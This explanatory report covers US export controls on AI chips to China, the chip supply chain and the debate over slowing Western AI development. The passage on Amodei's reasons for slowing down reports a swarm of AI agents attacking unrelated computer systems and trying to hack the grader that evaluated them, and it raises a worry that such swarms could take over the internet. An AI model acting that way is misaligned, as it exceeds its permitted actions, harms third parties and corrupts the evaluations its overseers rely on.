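# Can Western restrictions hold back China's technology, and what does the loss of American dominance mean for AI safety rules?

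## Two kinds of restriction, and what the United States has restricted since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of the same machines. Over the same period, Western countries have argued about whether to limit their own AI by licensing the most powerful systems, delaying their release or slowing the research behind them. Critics of both policies argue that restrictions in the West will not stop others from pursuing a technology.

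That objection combines two questions that need different evidence. One is about denial and the other is about restraint at home, and a government can practise either policy without the other. Denial means restricting what another country can buy, rent or copy. It works if that country ends up with less of the technology than it otherwise would, or gets it later. Restraint at home means that a country limits its own development or release of a technology. Whether restraint is pointless depends on what rivals would do in the meantime, how far behind they start, and how much of the danger comes from the country's own laboratories.

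The answers affect each other, because a country that slows its own AI gives up less of its lead if denial works than if it fails. It is therefore hard to reconcile the claim that export controls have crippled Chinese AI with the claim that an American slowdown would quickly hand China the lead. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment keep production in few places, which leaves fewer factories to monitor if states later agree to limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours governing AI through chips, but concedes that denial gives the excluded country a reason to smuggle, to find methods that need less computing power and to build its own supply chain.

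### How companies make an AI chip, and who holds each step

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run a model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that collects data on AI, describes how companies divide the work of making one. A designer such as Nvidia designs the circuit with specialised software and sends the files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips.

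The foundry prints the circuit onto a silicon disc, or wafer, with patterned light. Finer lines allow more transistors on each chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, which weigh about 165 tons each, and it has never delivered one to a customer in China.

Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which draws coarser lines. A foundry can partly make up for this by multi-patterning, which means splitting one dense pattern into several simpler ones and exposing the wafer to each in turn. This takes longer and adds chances for error. TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way (the figure names a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer). The Chinese foundry SMIC did the same for the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from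 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so memory companies stack layers of memory, and the stack sits beside the processor in the finished chip. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, against 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory, according to CSIS. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and lately the scarcest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that four American chip designers used nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, and that all three big suppliers have effectively sold out. Because of the shortage, suppliers lose less revenue when they may not ship memory to China, since they can sell it elsewhere. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC joins the memory and processor into one working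 unit.

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps as of July 2026.

| Step | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany and US) | top three: 74% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US), Huawei (China) | top firm: about 86% |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
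| Chipmaking equipment overall | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | top five firms: 70% |
| Making leading-edge processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan: 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | top firm: about 57%; all three: 100% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |

Most of these are market figures for 2025, but the Taiwanese share of leading-edge production comes from 2021 research. Nvidia's share depends on what is measured. Akimitsu uses analyst estimates that put its share of AI chips at 86 percent, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the units sold by the end of 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use.

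Several rows of the table list chokepoints, steps that so few suppliers can perform that they can cut others off. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one supplier, while nuclear technology, the usual model for controls of this kind, has more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules.

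The holder of a chokepoint can stop production more easily than it can profit from a higher price. Akimitsu explains this with a standard result from the theory of costs. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by roughly θ percent. Some chips need the metal gallium, but it is so small a part of their cost that even a large rise in its price barely changes the total. Without gallium, however, nobody can make those chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium because it built refineries while other countries let theirs close. The metal itself is a trace by-product of aluminium ores found in many countries. Those countries could build refineries again, but until they do, Beijing has the kind of hold over gallium refining that Washington and its allies have over lithography machines.

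### How American law reaches goods made in other countries

American companies lead in chip design, design software and much of the chipmaking equipment, but they do not run the Taiwanese foundries or most of the memory plants. A rule that covered only shipments from American ports would therefore miss most of the supply chain. To cover the rest, the United States uses two legal tools from its export control system. Under that system, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and services need a government licence before they go to certain buyers or countries.

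The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS judges contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them listed goods, and BIS usually presumes it will refuse one. Because the list works by name, a listed company can move business to a company that isn't on it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. In November 2020 Huawei, by then on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred some research teams and technology too. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

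The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can make a foreign company's output subject to American law. The rule dates from May 1959, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions*. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under American regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is itself such a product. Chips that a foundry in Taiwan makes with American tools can therefore need an American licence, even when neither the foundry nor the buyer is American. Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

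In May 2020 BIS used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign foundries made with American technology. The rule covers more than chipmakers. In June 2026 the German engineering company Robert Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for selling Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of sensors and automotive software between 2020 and 2024, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch made the sensors, a kind used in smartphones and cars, outside the United States.

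The system also depends on cooperation from allied governments. ASML needs Dutch permission as well as American, and the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their equipment rules closer to its own. Later American rules exempted countries whose controls matched American ones.

### What technological hegemony consists of

Technological hegemony is one state's ability to lead a technology, control its key inputs and set the terms on which others use it. Around 2022, the United States could do all three in AI to a large degree. Each ability has since weakened, but to very different degrees.

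In 2022 the leading models came overwhelmingly from American companies. In 2025, by the count of Epoch AI's data that Akimitsu uses, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68. In July 2026 Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Neither figure measures who has the best model, because the count gives minor and major models the same weight, and OpenRouter is a single platform whose customers may not resemble users in general. American companies have lost their near-monopoly, but they still make the most capable public models, with a lead of months.

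Control of inputs has changed least. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs for making them. That is still nearly true of EUV machines, advanced packaging and most HBM. Huawei, which makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. But this control always belonged more to a coalition than to the United States alone, because Washington could not replace ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix if their home governments stopped cooperating.

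The power to set terms has eroded most visibly. In October 2022 Washington imposed its rules first and negotiated with allies afterwards, and Beijing held back from serious countermeasures. China then put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. In May 2025 BIS told American makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. CRS notes that former US officials objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain over security controls. The United States can still fine a German company for what it sells to a Chinese one, but it now has to expect that China may withhold exports in return.

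### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The first broad chip rule followed on 7 October. It required licences for chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Total processing performance is a chip's rate of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence.

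Nvidia then designed chips that the rules did not cover. The A800 was essentially an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, went to customers including DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began restricting chips with scores as low as 1,600. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to catch small but efficient chips, and extended licensing requirements to more than 40 other countries to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but kept fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than training them.

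In December 2024, the United States announced a package of controls that targeted memory. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave the aim as further impairing China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. The package banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the HBM2E generation upwards, which Huawei was then buying from Samsung for its AI processors. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

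These rounds targeted China. The AI diffusion rule of 15 January 2025, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have applied licensing rules for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced no licensing, most of the world would have faced caps on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of refusal. The rule also covered the parameters of the most powerful closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. BIS did not complete the formal repeal until November 2026.

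Policy towards China itself then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. By August it had approved sales in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 percent payment.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, put the announcement into effect with conditions. BIS now considers applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It still presumes refusal for more powerful chips. A seller may ship to China no more than half as much of an eligible product as it has shipped to American customers.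 The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The legal basis for the payment is weaker. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore collects the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States from Taiwan for testing. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes it as debatable whether the tariff statute permits this and whether the ban on fees does, and reports finding no court decisions interpreting the ban.

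The new ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the 2022 threshold, though Nvidia's best chips have improved since. Denial depends on the performance gap between the chips that the rules withhold and those they allow. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could cut that gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The estimate describes what the rules permit. Chinese companies may receive less, because BIS can refuse a licence and Beijing has itself blocked H200 imports. In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again to cover Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

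## Can export controls hold China back? The case against and the case for

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, answered questions in Congress on 1 December 2026, two weeks after BIS issued its rule on rented chips. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* quotes his warning, in prepared remarks, that restricting American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". He accepted that national security rules out some sales, but argued that broad restrictions help China build the industry that Washington wants to hold back.

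Supporters of the controls argue that China will make advanced chips later than it otherwise would, and that this delay is valuable. They rarely claim that it will never make them. Some critics agree that controls can slow China's progress, including Wessner (2026), who denies in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can secure lasting American leadership. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the delay lasts and what its downsides are.

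### How controls could speed China up

The argument that export controls backfire starts with Chinese customers. For decades Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but most resisted because foreign chips were better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls weakened this resistance. A company that could lose access to Nvidia at any time has a reason to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chip is worse. Those orders pay for Huawei's next chip and for the Chinese machines and materials that go into it.

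CSIS supports this with market shares. Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 percent of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS concedes that the equipment gains probably come from factories making older kinds of chip, which matter less for AI. Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy helped the company's chip business, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*.

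The controls also cost American companies revenue. Capacity Media's *Nvidia CEO* reports that China once supplied about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, called the controls a "failure" in May 2025. Five months later, he claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Ma (2025), *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. The zero figure can't describe 2025 as a whole. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market that year at 55 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

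The lost sales matter because companies spend more on research when they can sell to a larger market. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, makes this point and cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. They also found that Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with ones from China and other countries. Lawfare calls for an equally ambitious industrial policy alongside the controls, not for lifting them.

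Software is even harder to restrict. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can now improve models through better algorithms and designs and cheaper ways of running them, and that scarce hardware pushes Chinese engineers to look for such methods. DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, partly by using memory carefully and training on data that other models had generated. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but it expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes adding other controls, including checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.

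Huang concludes that if American companies sell to China, Chinese developers will keep building with American technology and Washington will keep some influence over them. If they don't, he argues, Huawei will grow at home and then export a rival system, as it did with 5G telecoms equipment. In May 2026 he told Fox Business that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and already selling abroad.

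In the same interview, which appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang said China does not need Nvidia's chips. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping China dependent on them. Nvidia also has money at stake. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. His financial interest does not make the argument wrong, and CSIS and Chatham House, which do not sell chips, reach similar conclusions.

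### How controls could buy time

The case for controls begins with a modest aim. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours them, says they are meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress at the frontier. By that standard, a good Chinese model or a smuggled chip doesn't prove that the policy has failed. But the aims were not always so modest. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says they included preventing China from designing and making its own high-end chips. Huawei already designs and makes such chips in limited numbers, so the policy looks better when judged as an attempt to delay China than as an attempt to stop it.

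Delaying China's access to computing power is useful only if computing power matters. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argues in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that it will probably decide the contest. China has excellent engineers, ample energy and capable companies, but a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

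Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, uses the same premise to answer the point about efficiency. Its *2028* (2026) calls better algorithms "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If one laboratory has ten times as many chips as another, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the ratio of their effective computing power is still ten to one. The larger laboratory is also more likely to find the next such method, because the experiments needed to find it require chips. The reasoning assumes that good methods spread, or that the leader finds them too. It also leaves open how much better a model trained with ten times the computing power would be.

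Supporters dispute the claim that controls created China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later, well before the first broad controls. Feith adds that China came to lead in solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable American controls.

In his testimony *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen, a CSIS researcher speaking for himself, argues that foreign companies can strengthen Chinese competitors by selling to them. When Tesla began manufacturing in Shanghai, it developed Chinese suppliers that now also serve its rivals, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly went to work for competitors. Before October 2022, makers of chipmaking equipment helped Chinese factories plan, install and repair advanced production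 lines. Allen claims that selling to a competitor does not reliably slow it down and that refusing to sell does not reliably speed it up, but he does not claim that controls would have stopped China's rise in solar cells or cars.

These examples rebut only part of the backfire argument. They show that the Chinese government already wanted self-reliance, but CSIS's point was that Chinese customers did not. Some of Allen's evidence supports CSIS. After Washington restricted sales to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. By 2019 more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working on this, although no significant export controls applied to YMTC yet.

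Allen concludes that the controls increased China's desire for self-reliance, but that wanting an industry does not guarantee success in building one. SMIC, for example, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, never received it, and spent years stuck at the 7-nanometre generation. He also thinks no change in American policy would now persuade Beijing to stop pursuing self-reliance. If he is right, lifting the controls may not help, even if critics are correct that they backfired.

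Allen answers the objection about lost revenue by citing ASML's chief financial officer, who told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from worldwide demand for chips, whichever country makes them. A machine that ASML can't sell to China may go to Taiwan or the United States instead. This argument works while demand exceeds supply, as it does for high-bandwidth memory. It would be weaker in a slump, when other customers would not be waiting for machines.

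Supporters of export controls especially like to quote Chinese executives. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives whose models trail American ones have an obvious reason to blame their hardware, but some of their companies have also turned customers away. Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working* gives the example of Zhipu, a laboratory also known as Z.ai, which cut new subscriptions to its coding service to a fifth of their previous daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers.

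Feith counts smuggling as further evidence of "a policy that is biting". Smugglers would not take the risk if buyers could get the chips another way, so the trade shows that chips are scarce. But each successful shipment also makes them a little less scarce, so smuggling alone can't show whether the controls are working well enough.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes what supporters of export controls hope to gain. It presents two versions of 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies. Both are illustrations, given without probabilities.

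In one scenario, the United States and its allies tighten controls on chips and equipment, close off smuggling and rented computing, and stop Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Democracies use this lead to fix weaknesses in their computer systems and set international rules. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate on AI safety.

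In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese companies can meet demand at home with American chips, which frees older chips for the cheap data centres they sell abroad. Governments and laboratories on both sides hesitate to take safety measures that might slow them down.

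The paper has no scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, as CSIS fears, or in which Washington sells more chips and China stays dependent, as Huang hopes. By leaving these out, Anthropic assumes the answer to the main question in dispute, whether tighter controls produce a longer lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls would slow.

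### What each side counts as success

Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who wrote *Chip War*, assessed China's chipmaking, its models and its share of the world's AI data centres separately in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He found that the controls' effect differed across the three. He judged that they had badly hurt chipmaking. Without them, SMIC would probably have bought many EUV machines and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The controls had also kept Chinese hardware out of foreign data centres. The only exception he found was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government retracted. But the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models.

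Critics and supporters tend to pick different items from that list. Huang and CSIS look at who sells to Chinese customers. Feith thinks this is the wrong test, because American chips in China could help Chinese companies win customers everywhere else. Chatham House looks at the quality of Chinese models, while Asia Society looks at whether Chinese companies can serve those models to large numbers of users, which takes far more chips than the critics' examples of cheap training suggest.

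FDD hopes that scarce computing power will slow the Chinese military, while Huang says that China has more than enough for its national security needs. A government that is short of chips can supply its military first, so a shortage that ruins start-ups may barely affect the armed forces. How start-ups fare is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls slow the military.

The two sides also tend to discuss different controls. Refusing to sell China finished chips sends customers to Huawei, and most of the evidence that controls backfire concerns those customers. The best evidence that controls slow China down concerns chipmaking machines, because withholding them limits how many customers Huawei can supply. A government can restrict one without the other. In early 2026 Washington allowed H200 sales but withheld EUV machines, which comes close to combining Huang's advice on chips with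 Allen's on equipment. Miller argues that the equipment controls are part of the reason Chinese companies still wanted American chips.

### Why both cases depend on how fast AI advances

An export control can succeed over three years and still fail over fifteen. Which period matters more depends largely on when AI becomes powerful enough for a temporary lead to have permanent effects.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argues that the value of export controls depends on how close superintelligence is, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. If it is close, and only the best American chips can produce it, delaying China by even a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is not close, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market while Chinese suppliers improve. Brookings therefore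 supported looser controls. It cites an article by Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who also think that much depends on whether AI progress accelerates or levels off. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls throughout the supply chain.

In February 2026, Brookings chose the second possibility because progress from larger models seemed to have "hit a wall". That judgment did not hold up. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds and combines software flaws on its own. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. The conditional part of the argument still holds, because rapid progress does not necessarily give the leader a decisive or lasting advantage.

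By December the debate had moved to that point. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the two sides disagree about what happens once AI can build its own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect the leader to pull away, while Huang and his allies expect another ordinary step in development. Rhodium Group also modelled how the gap in computing power might change under two American policies. It measured the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad.

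| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computing power to China through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighten and enforce controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate under either policy, tighter controls leave a wider gap in every column. According to the backfire argument, the rates would differ because tighter controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly. If that is entirely true, tightening always brings quick growth, renting always brings slow growth, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Tightening would then give the United States a larger lead in 2027 and the same lead in 2030. The disadvantage would come later, when China would have a stronger chip industry than it would have had under renting.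 On these figures, even if tighter controls backfire completely, they are the worse policy only for someone who cares more about the 2030s than about the next few years.

Chinese companies' reactions to the November 2026 rule fit both cases. Tencent said its next models could take longer. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next models on chips of its own design, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he would rather see the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, now thinks that the original 2022 controls look prescient and that Chinese developers risk falling further behind. Both he and the Chinese adviser could be right if the controls hold China back this decade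 but help its own industry grow in later ones.

### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much present revenue to give up for future security, but much of it is about facts.

One such question is how many good AI chips China can make without foreign machines and memory, and how many it would have made without the controls. Rising Chinese market shares don't settle this, because a company can take half of a market by improving or because its main competitor had to leave.

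Analysts also disagree about leakage. Anthropic and Feith say that Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models, so the effect of well-enforced controls is still unknown. Chatham House thinks any such controls will always leak. To judge between these views, we need to know how much computing power reaches China in these ways and how much of it enforcement can stop.

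The last is how strongly a model's abilities depend on computing power. If ten times as many chips produce a lead of only a few months, even perfectly enforced controls would gain little time. But leaky controls may be worth a good deal of lost revenue if the lead is years long and grows as AI takes over more of the research.

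## Should the West limit its own AI if China might not? Three answers

Supporters of export controls want the United States to have a longer lead over China, but they disagree about what to do with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to use part of it to make AI safer. Others think talk of a race has made AI more dangerous. Beijing objects to any plan that begins with an American lead.

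### Don't slow down, because China won't

Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the large American defence budget.

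Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump did not agree, and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On 26 September, after a summit with President Xi, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

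The argument against an American halt is that AI will largely decide which country is stronger, and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can accept both claims. If the technology will exist anyway, a halt does not remove the danger, and it leaves the most powerful systems to a government that Americans trust less.

A short lead makes the argument more urgent. In June David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, warned that the United States could lose its lead through overregulation, Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. On that estimate, a one-year pause would erase the lead if China kept its pace.

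None of these men rejects all safeguards. Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics. Bessent told a House committee that the administration was working on a framework to speed up innovation while keeping AI safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also warned against letting large laboratories capture the regulators.

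Sacks even told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He objected to their asking for regulation first, and suspected they were doing so to protect their position. But if these two companies set the frontier, as he says, a voluntary slowdown would shorten the American lead about as much as a compulsory one, so this part of his complaint is about who decides and has little to do with China.

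Trump estimated that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about double Sacks's estimate. A delay of a few months endangers a longer lead less, so Trump's figure weakens the case for refusing any delay. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, denies that regulation explains China's progress. If he is right, cutting American rules would not stop China from catching up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety rules would cost too little to decide the race, because the United States had about ten times as much computing power.

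### Slow down, but only within the lead

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because companies increasingly use it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

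His other reason is an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

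His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is to embed evaluators in every frontier company. Outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, would have the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Without such checks, companies would have little reason to trust each other's promises to slow down.

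Next, AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of these agreements would raise legal problems, so governments would have to support them.

The last step is global coordination, which includes China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the agreements Amodei has in mind, which include bans on certain dangerous uses, testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to achieve, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheater a decisive military advantage.

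Until such an agreement exists, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticizes this reasoning, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Amodei expects Chinese projects to take safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He fears that even if China avoided an accident, it could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

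### Why Amodei also wants tighter export controls

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk. But he says that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his later essay. That lead is shorter than the extra time he wants.

To hold China back, Amodei wants the tighter controls of Anthropic's first scenario for 2028 and better protection against the theft of models. He thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, China would close a nine-month lead in 18 months and an 18-month lead in three years.

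However, Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months, long before the controls would have their full effect. A slowdown now would have to rely mostly on the existing lead.

Other supporters of denial think it would also help diplomacy. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want a longer American lead to gain time and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want governments to develop verification technology in case pacing becomes necessary. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin also expects stronger controls to help Washington if it ever seeks an AI treaty with China.

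A longer lead could give American companies more time to be careful, but it could also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

### From a plan to a proposed law

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals:

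- Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent organisations would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A powerful new model could not help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

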